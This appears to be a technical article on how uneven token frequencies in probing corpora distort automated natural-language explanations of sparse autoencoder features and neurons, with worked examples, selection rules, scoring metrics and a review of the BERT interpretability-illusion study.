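# How Token Frequency in the Probing Corpus Distorts Automated Feature Explanations

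## How a feature gets its explanation and its score

In automated feature explanation, one language model reads passages in which a small part of another model was active, then writes a phrase describing what the passages have in common. Researchers adopted the method because a large model has too many parts for people to inspect by hand.

The resulting phrase can omit much of what activates a feature. On Neuronpedia, a public website that stores explanations for open models, the label for one feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B is about occurrences of the word "the", and "the" predominates in the 45 passages the site keeps for that feature. But Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tested the feature on nearly every token in the model's vocabulary and found 22 that activate it, none of which appear in those passages.

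### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Berman and Stapleton (2026), in *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers*, describe byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building a model's vocabulary of tokens. A program starts with single characters, merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in some body of text into a new token, and repeats. Common words therefore tend to become single tokens, and rare words tend to be split into several. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

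At every token position, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called its activation vector. A neuron is a single computing element that contributes one number per position. Early researchers tried to identify what each neuron represented, but this was difficult because most neurons are active in several unrelated kinds of context.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a small network whose encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f$, and whose decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, give the two steps as

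$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training sets the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The training objective balances keeping the copy $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ against keeping very few entries of $f$ above zero, typically under 1%. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. Researchers hope that, with so few features active at each position, each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing. A feature might be active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", for instance, or on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve".

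Dictionaries usually hold between 16,384 and 262,144 features. The Gemma feature with the label about "the" is number 1830 of 16,384 in a dictionary for layer 18, where on average about 74 features are active at any one position. (Its SAE uses a variant of ReLU that also sets small positive values to zero.)

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses "unit" for anything inside a network that yields a single number for a given input, including neurons, features, and any direction in the space of activation vectors. The same automated explanation methods work on all of them. Researchers have no correct explanation of a unit to compare the automated one against, because training produces features without anyone deciding what they should mean.

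### From corpus to explanation

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) introduces an open-source pipeline, a version of which runs on Neuronpedia. The paper illustrates the pipeline with a feature active in phrases such as "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

The pipeline starts with a probing corpus, the text searched for feature activations. Paulo and colleagues used a 10-million-token sample of RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text, split into 256-token stretches. The software runs the model on each stretch, uses the SAE to convert the activation vectors at the chosen layer into feature values, and records where each feature was above zero and by how much.

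The pipeline can only find examples of a feature that occur in the corpus. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15% of the features in each layer were never active in the 10 million tokens, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs, the share that were never active fell to 5%. When Paulo and colleagues kept the short stretches but took them from the Pile, another public collection and a closer match to the SAEs' training text, it was only 1%. The smaller dictionary for the same model, with 16,000 features, had fewer rarely active ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary had learned features more specific to its training data.

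Neuronpedia's pages for Gemma 2 2B use a smaller run of 36,864 prompts from a version of the Pile without its copyrighted parts. Each prompt has 128 tokens, for a total of 4,718,592 token positions. The site lists an activation density of 0.404% for feature 1830, so the feature is active at roughly 19,000 of these positions. The 45 stored passages are a very small selection from them.

Some selection of examples is unavoidable because the explainer, the language model that writes the explanation, can read only a limited amount of text. Some pipelines pick the strongest activations, while others sample across the whole range. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 activating examples of 32 tokens each. In each example, delimiters mark the active tokens, and a list of their activation strengths comes after the text. For the feature that is active on "circle back" and "retreat",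 the explainer described prepositions and verbs that express directional movement or change, often a return or a reversal.

Two details of the prompt are relevant to token frequency. First, it instructs the explainer to describe briefly what the examples share, allows it to leave out uninformative examples, and forbids lists of possible interpretations. These instructions make sense if the aim is a readable label, but they favour whatever pattern most of the 40 passages show, so a minority pattern is unlikely to be mentioned. Second, the prompt contains no passages in which the feature was inactive. An explainer that repeatedly finds the same token between the delimiters must rely on its general knowledge of the language to infer how often that token occurs elsewhere in the corpus and whether the feature ignores it there.

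### Three scores

A scorer, also a language model, receives the explanation and tries to predict where the unit is active. Oikarinen and colleagues insist that the test passages should differ from those the explainer saw, since otherwise an explanation could score well merely by fitting its own examples. In the usual setup, the new passages still come from the same corpus, so a good score is evidence only that the explanation carries over to more text of the same kind.

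The oldest measure is the simulation score, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2. The scorer reads a set of passages and assigns a predicted activation to every token. If $a_{st}$ is the true activation at token $t$ of passage $s$, and $\hat{a}_{st}$ the prediction, the score is the Pearson correlation over all tokens together, which Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes as

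$$r = \frac{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(a_{st}-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{s,t}(\hat a_{st}-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages. A perfect prediction gives $r = 1$, and an unrelated one gives $r$ of about 0. Multiplying all the predictions by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change $r$, so the scorer has to predict the pattern of activations but not their scale.

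Detection and fuzzing replace the numerical prediction with a yes-or-no question. In detection, the scorer sees whole passages and decides which of them activate the feature. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked tokens are instances of what the explanation describes. Some passages carry marks on the truly active tokens and others carry marks on the wrong ones. The measure for both is balanced accuracy:

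$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{share of positives accepted} + \text{share of negatives rejected}\right)$$

The positives are the activating passages in detection and the correctly marked ones in fuzzing. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. Plain accuracy would be misleading because the two groups are often different sizes. In early experiments described in a 2024 write-up, EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, used 50 activating passages and 20 others for each feature. A scorer that always answered "yes" would have been right on 71% of these passages but had a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

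EleutherAI discusses a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". To illustrate the formulas with invented counts, suppose that "stop" occurs 200 times in a million tokens: 70 times after "don't", 30 times after "won't" and 100 times elsewhere. Suppose too that the feature is equally strong at each of its 100 active positions, and that the scorer predicts activation exactly where the explanation applies. For an on-off pattern this rare, $r$ is approximately the number of correct hits divided by the square root of (active positions × predicted positions). Over the whole corpus, the explanation "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, scores $100/\sqrt{100 \times 200}$, or 0.71. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow, scores $70/\sqrt{100 \times 70}$, or 0.84.

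Detection ranks the two explanations in the opposite order. The broad explanation catches every activating passage. Its only errors are on random passages that contain "stop" in some other use, perhaps one 32-token passage in 300, so its balanced accuracy is above 0.99. The narrow explanation misses 30% of activating passages and scores 0.85.

In practice, simulation behaves more like detection than the figure of 0.71 suggests. Running a scorer over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so researchers usually run it on a mix of the passages with the highest activations and a few random ones. The wrong kind of "stop" almost never appears in such a mix, so the broad explanation scores very well. EleutherAI similarly criticizes simulation for rewarding explanations that cover the active positions while barely penalizing them for covering too much else. The group acknowledges that detection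 and fuzzing share this weakness when the counterexamples are random.

The newer scores, detection and fuzzing, have spread largely because they cost less. Paulo and colleagues estimate that they are at least five times cheaper than the cheapest form of simulation. On 800 explanations, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing but only 0.44 for detection. The gap makes sense because simulation and fuzzing both depend on which token activates the feature, while detection depends on which passage does. In these experiments, explanations assigned to features at random had a median of 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection, while the pipeline's real explanations had medians of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection.

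### Uneven token frequencies

All of this takes place on text in which a few tokens fill much of the space. If one ranks the words of a large corpus from most to least frequent, the frequency of a word is roughly inversely proportional to its rank:

$$f_r \approx \frac{f_1}{r}$$

The second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, and the hundredth most common about a hundredth as often. This is Zipf's law, named after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf, who popularised it. Linders and Louwerse (2022), in *Zipf's law revisited*, credit Estoup with the first report. The law holds approximately for both words and tokens. Berman and Stapleton found that token frequencies moved closer to it with each round of byte-pair merging. The law fits worst for the most common and the rarest words. The few most common words are even more common than it predicts, and the rarest follow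 no smooth curve because many occur only once.

If Gemma's 256,000 tokens followed the law exactly, the most common token would fill about 7.7% of all positions and the top hundred would fill about 40%. In Neuronpedia's run of 4.7 million positions, the most common token would occur about 362,000 times, the ten-thousandth about 36 times, and every token in the bottom half of the vocabulary fewer than three times. The rarest tokens are probably even rarer in practice, because the vocabulary covers many languages and the Pile is mostly English.

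The same unevenness changes which faults a score can detect. Suppose the explanation again names a word and leaves out the context, but the word is now the most common token in the corpus and the feature is active on only a small part of its occurrences. If tokens fell independently of one another, 92% of random 32-token passages would contain the word. A scorer that applied the explanation literally would accept nearly all of them, and the detection score would fall to about 0.54, whereas the same fault barely lowered the score for "stop". The fuzzing score would still be about 0.96 with one mark per passage, because a misplaced mark seldom lands on the word. Paulo and colleagues report from their own results that explanations that identify the right tokens but not the right contexts can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially when the tokens are common.

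### Three complaints

Critics of automated explanation make three complaints that are easy to confuse because each can be stated as "the label only reflects which words are common".

One complaint is that an explanation holds only for the corpus it came from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took a single neuron in BERT, an earlier Google language model, and looked at the sentences that activated it most in several corpora. The neuron appeared to stand for the meanings of songs in questions from the website Quora, and for historical events with dates in Wikipedia text. Neither reading fitted in novels. OpenAI similarly warned that its own explanations describe a correlation and so could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Researchers can test this complaint by keeping the network fixed and changing the text.

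An explanation may also describe a token pattern that requires no learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested for this by keeping the text the same and training SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well as those for trained models. A random network still gives each token its own consistent vector, which an SAE can pick out. The label "the word 'return'" could be accurate for such a feature, in this corpus and in others, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a discovery about what the model learned in training.

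The remaining complaint is about the score. Chen examined stored fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia and wrote a rule that ignores the explanation and only counts the marked tokens in each passage. Given the number of marks in the wrongly marked passages, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models that had done the scoring. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures of explanation quality by deleting half of the correct labels for a concept, or adding many wrong ones, and checking whether the measure dropped. Only five measures passed both tests. Pearson correlation was one of them, but even it failed on the usual mixture of top and random passages. These problems don't settle whether any given explanation is true, but they make a high score weaker evidence that it is.

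Evidence for one of these complaints is often weak evidence for the others. BERT's neuron may have learned something complicated, with each corpus showing a different part of it. If so, the corpus complaint applies to the neuron but the no-learning complaint doesn't. A feature in a random network can still have a label that is correct on any text. Chen's counting rule would work equally well if every explanation on Neuronpedia were perfect, because it doesn't use the explanations. The 22 missing tokens support the corpus complaint against feature 1830's label, but they don't show whether an untrained network would have produced a similar feature or whether "the" would give the label a high score anyway.

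## How common tokens come to dominate the evidence

A token can fill a feature's activating examples because the feature prefers it or because the corpus is full of it. To separate the two causes, suppose the probing corpus has $N$ token positions, a token $t$ fills a share $p_t$ of them, and a pipeline keeps the positions where the activation $a$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. The number of examples to expect from $t$ is

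$$E[n_t] = N \times p_t \times P(a>\theta \mid t)$$

The product $N p_t$ is the number of times the token occurs. The last factor is the share of those occurrences on which the feature's activation passes the threshold, and it is the only factor that describes the feature. If one token is 10,000 times as common as another, it will supply more examples unless the feature is at least 10,000 times as likely to pass the threshold on the rarer token.

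Bayes' rule gives the mix of tokens among the examples:

$$P(t \mid a>\theta) = \frac{p_t \; P(a>\theta \mid t)}{P(a>\theta)}$$

The explainer sees a sample from $P(t \mid a>\theta)$, the distribution of tokens on which the feature is active. But a claim such as "this feature responds to geographical terms" is about $P(a>\theta \mid t)$, the probability that the feature is active on a given token.

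A common token can supply most of a feature's activating examples even when the feature is inactive on most uses of that token. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of the occurrences of a thousand rare geographical terms, each of which fills one position in a million. It is also active on 5% of the occurrences of "the", those in passages about geography, and "the" fills 5% of the corpus. The feature is then active on the rare terms at 0.09% of all positions and on "the" at 0.25%. Of 40 randomly chosen activating examples, about 29 would show it active on "the". Its overall rate of 0.34% is ordinary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports averages of 0.44% for features that reappear when training starts from a different random seed and 0.18% for those that don't.

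### Lift

Dividing by the token's frequency removes its influence. The result is the token's lift, the number of times more common it is where the feature is active than in the corpus as a whole:

$$L_\theta(t) = \frac{P(t \mid a>\theta)}{p_t} = \frac{P(a>\theta \mid t)}{P(a>\theta)}$$

In the geography example, "the" has a lift of about 15 and each rare term has a lift of about 265. The rare terms' lift is 18 times that of "the", which is the ratio of 90% to 5%.

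*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a real example from SAEs trained on a one-layer language model. One feature is active on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, a lift of about 620. The feature is therefore roughly 3,300 times as likely to be active on an Arabic token as on any other, which more than offsets other tokens being about 770 times as common. Automated explanation works as often as it does because many features have preferences this strong.

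Bricken and colleagues used a closely related quantity, $\log\big(P(s \mid \text{Arabic})/P(s)\big)$ for a string $s$, to test whether text was Arabic. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals $P(\text{Arabic} \mid s)/P(\text{Arabic})$, so the string's frequency cancels here too.

Lift is noisy for rare tokens. A token that occurs only once, at a position where the feature happens to be active, gets the highest lift possible for that feature. Suppose 50,000 tokens each occur once, and a feature is active on 0.4% of positions for reasons unrelated to any of them. About 200 of those tokens would reach a lift of 250 by coincidence. A ranking by lift therefore needs a minimum count or some smoothing of small counts.

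### A worked example

So far we have treated a feature as either active or inactive. Many pipelines keep the strongest activations, so a token's share of the evidence depends on the spread of its activations as well as its frequency.

In a corpus of 5 million tokens, a hypothetical feature is active only on the tokens "the" and "isthmus". Its activations on each token follow a normal distribution, with negative values counted as zero.

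- "the" has $p = 0.05$, so it occurs 250,000 times. Its activations have mean 10 and standard deviation 5.
- "isthmus" has $p = 0.000001$, so it occurs about 5 times. Its activations have mean 18 and standard deviation 3.

By ordinary standards, the feature responds more strongly to "isthmus" than to "the". But suppose the pipeline keeps only the 20 highest activations. If they all come from "the", the cut-off is the activation exceeded by 20 of its 250,000 occurrences, a share of 0.00008. For a normal distribution, that is 3.78 standard deviations above the mean, or an activation of about 28.9. This is 3.6 standard deviations above the mean for "isthmus", so each occurrence of "isthmus" has about a 0.00014 chance of reaching it. The expected number of examples from five occurrences is 0.0007, so the explainer will almost certainly receive 20 examples of "the".

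An occurrence of "isthmus" is still 1.8 times as likely to reach the top 20 as an occurrence of "the", but "the" occurs 50,000 times as often. The mean for "isthmus" would have to be about 26 before one example could be expected in the top 20.

More text makes this worse. With 5 billion tokens instead of 5 million, the cut-off for the top 20 rises to about 36, and the expected number of "isthmus" examples falls to 0.000003. An activation of 30 is four standard deviations above the mean for both tokens. Above that point, even a single occurrence of "the" is more likely to reach a given activation than a single occurrence of "isthmus", because activations on "the" have a wider spread. Real activations may not follow a normal distribution, so the exact figures depend on an assumption about the tails, but the factor of 50,000 doesn't.

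Lift also changes with the activation threshold, so a lift reported without its threshold is a poor measure of how strongly a feature prefers a token. At a threshold of zero, the two tokens have almost the same lift, 20.0 for "the" and 20.5 for "isthmus", because the feature is active on nearly every occurrence of both. At a threshold of 18, the lift is 20 for "the" and 182 for "isthmus", and at 28.9 it is 20 and 36.

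### Tokens that never turn up

A rarer token may not be in the corpus at all. If tokens fall independently, the chance that a token with frequency $p$ is absent from $N$ positions is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

For $p = 0.0000001$ and 5 million tokens, the chance of no occurrences is $e^{-0.5}$, or 0.61. It would be 0.37 in the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues searched, and about 0.00005 in the 100 million that Bricken and colleagues used for their displays. A 95% chance of at least one occurrence requires 30 million tokens.

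The explainer needs an occurrence on which the feature is active, so the relevant frequency is $p_t \times P(a>\theta \mid t)$. A token ten times as common, on which the feature is active one time in ten, also has a 61% chance of leaving no example in 5 million tokens. The formula underestimates this chance because rare words cluster. A document that mentions an isthmus once will probably mention it again, so the word's occurrences are concentrated in fewer documents. Bricken and colleagues took only ten tokens from each passage, so their sample covered far more passages than continuous text of the same length would have.

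Whole features can be missing from the evidence in the same way. In *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 65,536 features for Mistral-7B-Instruct and searched about 12 million tokens of held-out text for passages that activated them. Explanations based on the top passages succeeded for 59% of the features that were active in that text, but for only 23% of the whole dictionary. This implies that roughly 60% of the features had no usable activations.

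A larger corpus adds tokens that a smaller one lacks, but as the worked example shows, it doesn't bring a rare token into the top 20. A token can therefore be missing from the stored examples either because the corpus lacks it or because more common tokens fill the top 20. Either could explain the gap of 22 tokens that Liu and colleagues found for feature 1830.

### Four selection rules

Pipelines differ in how they pick examples from the active positions, and the choice determines which quantity the examples estimate.

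**Highest-value sampling** sorts positions by activation and keeps the top few. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), for example, ranks the passages stored on Neuronpedia by their maximum activation and keeps up to 12 distinct ones. *Circuit Insights* (2025) uses a looser version as one of its baselines, drawing 15 passages at random from the top 1,000. In both cases the examples estimate $P(t \mid a>\theta)$ for a high $\theta$, so each token's expected share of them is fully weighted by its corpus frequency. The looser version makes "isthmus" only slightly more likely to appear. The top 1,000 positions have activations of about 23 or more, and 15 draws from them would contain 0.003 "isthmus" examples on average.

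**Sampling active positions at random** gives every position with an activation above zero the same chance of selection. The examples therefore estimate $P(t \mid a>0)$, the mix of tokens on which the feature is active. Token frequency again has its full effect on this mix, but the examples include "the" at its typical activation of about 10, whereas the highest-values rule includes it only at 29 or more.

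In stratified sampling by activation level, the pipeline divides the active positions into groups by strength and draws the same number of examples from each. If the groups are deciles, each holds a tenth of the active positions, so every position has the same overall chance of selection and the expected mix of tokens is the same as under random selection. The only gain is that the examples are guaranteed to cover a range of strengths. Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range from zero to the maximum into intervals of equal width, which greatly overrepresents strong activations. In the worked example, with a maximum of about 33 and 11 intervals, the top interval would hold about 8 positions and the interval from 9 to 12 about 59,000, yet each would supply the same number of examples. Within any one interval, common tokens still dominate in proportion to their frequency.

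The pipeline can give each distinct token equal weight by grouping positions by token, then either taking the same number of examples from each token or ranking tokens by their average activation. This estimates the feature's response given the token, without weighting by frequency. "Isthmus" comes first, with an average activation of 18 against 10.

| Rule, applied to the worked example | What the examples estimate | Weighted by frequency? | "isthmus" examples expected |
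|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values, 20 examples | Token mix among the strongest activations | Yes | 0.0007 |
| Random active positions, 20 examples | Token mix among all activations | Yes | 0.0004 |
| Deciles, 2 examples from each | Token mix among all activations, at a spread of strengths | Yes | 0.0004 |
| 11 equal-width intervals, 2 examples from each | Token mix at each strength | Yes, within each interval | 0.0016 |
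| Equal weight per distinct token, up to 10 examples each | Response given the token | No | 5 |

An explainer would get the same impression of this feature under three of the four rules. Paulo and colleagues compared top, random and decile selection and found that changing the rule does alter the explanations of real features, but stratifying by activation does not correct an imbalance between tokens.

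Equal weighting gives imprecise averages as much influence as precise ones. The average for "isthmus" rests on five occurrences and has a standard error of 1.3, against 0.01 for "the". Tokens missing from the corpus get no weight under any rule. Liu and colleagues avoid both problems by placing each vocabulary token in a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. But a template supplies almost no context, so a feature that is active on "the" only in passages about geography would probably not activate.

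Rare tokens also tend to be longer than common ones and are more often capitalised. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) controlled for both differences in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which tested whether models process rare and common tokens through different components. They sorted tokens into frequency bands, each spanning a factor of about 3.5, and built separate test sequences from each band, with a control that drew tokens in proportion to their frequency. They kept only lowercase words and matched word lengths across bands. A plain average over distinct tokens has no such controls, so an apparent preference for rare words could be a preference for long words or names.

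Wu and colleagues also consider every word in a fixed vocabulary once. They compare the word's output vector with the feature's vector and lower the scores of words that align well with every feature. They do this to avoid what they call frequency bias, meaning that a text has one topic but as many small word patterns as it has tokens, so the patterns crowd out the topic in the top passages. In one of their examples, the top passages for a feature all contain "again". That is weak evidence of bias, because a feature that really responded to "again" would produce the same list. Their method avoids the corpus by not using activations on running text, so it also doesn't measure when the feature activates.

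### Frequency inside summary statistics

Frequency can enter a measurement even when its description suggests otherwise. Token entropy, a measure of how widely a unit's activation is spread over different tokens, is an example. *TopK Language Models* (2025) first computes what it calls the mean response of a neuron to token $d$:

$$\mu_d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,d_i=d} h(i)$$

Here $h(i)$ is the activation at position $i$ and $N$ is the number of tokens in the corpus. Dividing by $N$ rather than by the number of times $d$ occurs makes $\mu_d$ the token's average activation multiplied by its frequency. The paper then scales these values into shares $q_d$ that sum to one and computes their entropy, $-\sum_d q_d \log q_d$.

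In the worked example, $\mu$ is 0.5 for "the" and 0.000018 for "isthmus". The entropy is about 0.0004, close to the minimum of zero, so the feature looks like a pure detector of "the". Dividing each sum by the token's own count raises the entropy to 0.65, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two tokens. The lower entropy correctly describes where the activation falls in the corpus, but it is not evidence that the feature can't respond to anything else.

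*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) mixes the two weightings in one statistic. It ranks tokens by average activation, which ignores frequency, then computes the top 30 tokens' share of the feature's total activation, which depends on frequency. "Isthmus" would rank first but contribute 90 of the 2.5 million units of activation.

### When the common token is the right answer

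The label "the word 'the'" is good for the feature in the worked example. It fits more than 99.99% of the active positions, and the feature is active on 98% of the occurrences of "the". Because "the" is so common, the label misses an exception, but this matters only to someone who takes the label as complete or as a description of what activates the feature most. The same label would be badly wrong for the geography feature. The two cases differ in $P(a>0 \mid \text{"the"})$, which is 0.98 for the first feature and 0.05 for the second, and an explainer can't estimate this probability from activating examples alone.

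Bricken and colleagues gave their explainer, Claude 2, some of the missing information. It received 49 examples per feature, including five random ones and ten that showed the feature's top tokens in other contexts. If a feature is active on "the" only in writing about machine learning, those ten examples show "the" in writing about other subjects.

Such features are common. One of the team's larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that respond mainly to "the", each in its own kind of context. The explanation "the word 'the'" would name the right token for all of them but wouldn't distinguish any of them from the others.

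Features devoted to a very common token regardless of context seem to be rarer. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, only 5.7% of single-token features (those whose activation one token dominates) belong to the thousand most common tokens, while 66.5% belong to tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000. The top thousand are 2% of GPT-2's vocabulary, so they have more than their share of these features. But they would fill about two-thirds of the positions in text that followed Zipf's law, so they appear in activating examples far more often than their share of dedicated features would suggest. A label that names only a very common token is worth checking for a context the explainer missed.

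### When rare tokens fill the top

The highest-values rule can also err in the opposite direction. If the worked example were changed so that "isthmus" occurred 50 times with a mean activation of 40, nearly all its occurrences would exceed the highest value for "the", and it would take all 20 places. The explainer would describe a feature for "isthmus", even though that word accounts for 0.02% of the active positions. Random selection would almost always show 20 examples of "the".

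The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises a similar objection to Anthropic's best-known feature, named after the Golden Gate Bridge in a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. It argues that the name fits only very strong activations, which its author estimates by eye from a published graph to be under 10% of the total. Anthropic's own automated ratings classed text at the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. The post also objects that Anthropic showed examples from equal-width activation intervals without giving the share of activations in each, so readers can't tell that the top intervals, where the examples fit the name best, contain very few activations.

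A reply under the post argues for giving strong activations some extra emphasis because they affect the model's output more. It proposes weighting each position by its activation and measuring what share of the total falls on text about the bridge. Bricken and colleagues had already done this for the Arabic feature. Arabic makes up only 25% of the tokens where that feature is barely active but 98% of those where the activation exceeds 5. The label passes this test because most of the total activation comes from Arabic text. The label "isthmus" in the altered example fails because 50 activations of about 40 add up to less than 0.1% of the total.

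### Ordinary text as the standard

Weighting by frequency is correct when the question is what a feature does on ordinary text. If a label is wrong about token $t$ in a share $e_t$ of cases, its error rate on running text is

$$\sum_t p_t \, e_t$$

An error about "the" therefore counts 50,000 times as much as an error about "isthmus" made at the same rate. Weighting by frequency also suits anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. The post on the Golden Gate feature gives the hypothetical example of shutting a model down whenever a "code error" feature is active. The rate of false alarms would depend on how common the harmless text that activates the feature is, so giving every distinct token equal weight would produce the wrong estimate. Equal weighting is better for finding out which inputs a feature can detect, or how it would behave on a rare input that matters.

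Researchers can use importance sampling, which means oversampling informative positions and then weighting each result by how common such positions actually are. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used this technique in a human evaluation of explanations of image networks, and reached similar accuracy to uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the samples.

The correct weights cause another problem when features are sparse. Bricken and colleagues tried them when scoring explanations of features that were typically active on between one position in a thousand and one in a million, so almost all the weight went to random passages in which the feature was inactive. A scorer could do well by predicting zero nearly everywhere, while even a small rate of false alarms lowered the score sharply. The team reported that these scores favoured overly narrow explanations, and it left the weights out of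 its main results.

Each frequency $p_t$ depends on the corpus, so a claim about "ordinary text" has to specify which text. Suppose we run the geography feature on a collection of technical notes in which "the" fills 0.5% of positions instead of 5%, while the rare terms stay as common as before. The share of activating examples that show "the" drops from 74% to 22%, even though the feature responds to each token as it did before.

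## The same unit explained from different corpora

If the corpus determines which tokens appear in the activating examples, the same unit may receive different explanations on different corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues found this in BERT in 2021, two years before OpenAI used a language model to interpret the examples. Researchers have since tried similar changes of dataset with SAE features and image classifiers.

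### Four corpora for BERT

The BERT study used 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT places a special token before each sentence, and that token's activation vector in the final layer, a list of 768 numbers, serves as a summary of the sentence. The team treated each entry in the vector as a neuron and, for each neuron, looked at the ten sentences in each corpus with the highest values.

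Neuron 221 seemed to stand for songs in the Quora text and for dated events in the Wikipedia text, but its top sentences from the novels describe people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

To find out how typical this was, annotators looked for shared properties in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a randomly weighted mixture of all the neurons), or ten random sentences. Two annotators read each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not which kind of set it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the 25 neuron sets, 82% of the 33 random-direction sets and 14% of the 29 random-sentence sets.

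The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with the same meaning in every corpus would have one. The paper reports 25 neurons, but its counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, so the average probably comes from fewer neurons. Comparing two samples of the same corpus would also have helped, because some new patterns may appear whenever the sentences change.

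Training gives no special role to a direction picked at random, yet the top sentences for random directions looked as meaningful as those for neurons. A clear pattern in ten top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the network uses a direction to represent anything.

One of the three causes Bolukbasi and colleagues propose is that sentences from different corpora occupy different regions of activation space. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from using its activation vector, with high accuracy. The top sentences for a given neuron therefore come from a different region in each corpus.

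Another cause is that BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are often close together and share a topic. Unusual sentences also contribute. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places for that corpus, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But different corpora still gave different patterns after the team removed the most distant 10%.

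The third cause is the annotators. The most generous of the six found 1.6 patterns per direction, and the strictest found 0.56.

### Words that follow a neuron across corpora

The same paper distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept. A **global concept** has a direction along which sentences about it become more common, whatever the starting point. A **dataset-level concept** also has such a direction, but the trend holds only in the region that one corpus occupies. A **local concept** is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction. Top examples can look equally convincing in all three cases, but only a global concept supports an explanation that also applies to other text.

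To look for the first two kinds, the team used individual tokens as stand-ins for concepts, choosing the 915 that occur at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus's sentences by activation, split them into five equal groups, and checked whether the token's count rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. Five numbers in random order would rise or fall steadily with a probability of 2/5!, or 1.7%.

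The table gives the share of neuron-token pairs with a steady trend in every corpus listed. The third column includes only pairs whose trend has the same direction in every corpus. The last column gives the share that would agree in direction if trends were independent across corpora, calculated from the single-corpus rates.

| Corpora | Steady trend in each | Same direction in all | Expected by coincidence |
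|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 27.0% | – | – |
| Wikipedia Q&A | 22.7% | – | – |
| Wikipedia | 29.6% | – | – |
| Quora | 27.8% | – | – |
| Novels, Wikipedia Q&A | 7.4% | 5.9% | 3.1% |
| Novels, Wikipedia | 9.9% | 8.6% | 4.0% |
| Wikipedia Q&A, Wikipedia | 10.9% | 10.7% | 3.4% |
| Novels, Quora | 9.2% | 7.8% | 3.8% |
| Wikipedia Q&A, Quora | 7.7% | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Wikipedia, Quora | 9.8% | 8.1% | 4.1% |
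| Novels, Wikipedia Q&A, Wikipedia | 4.2% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Novels, Wikipedia Q&A, Quora | 3.0% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Novels, Wikipedia, Quora | 3.9% | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| Wikipedia Q&A, Wikipedia, Quora | 4.2% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| All four | 1.9% | 1.6% | 0.06% |

Within one corpus, an average neuron has a steady trend for between 208 and 271 of the 915 tokens. It has a trend in the same direction in all four corpora for only about 15 tokens, but this is about 25 times what coincidence would produce, so some global directions do exist. A trend in one corpus poorly predicts the trend in another. If a token rises steadily with a neuron in the novels, there is a 29% chance that it also does so on Quora, compared with 14% for any token. The two corpora drawn from Wikipedia agree best, and almost none of their shared trends reverse direction.

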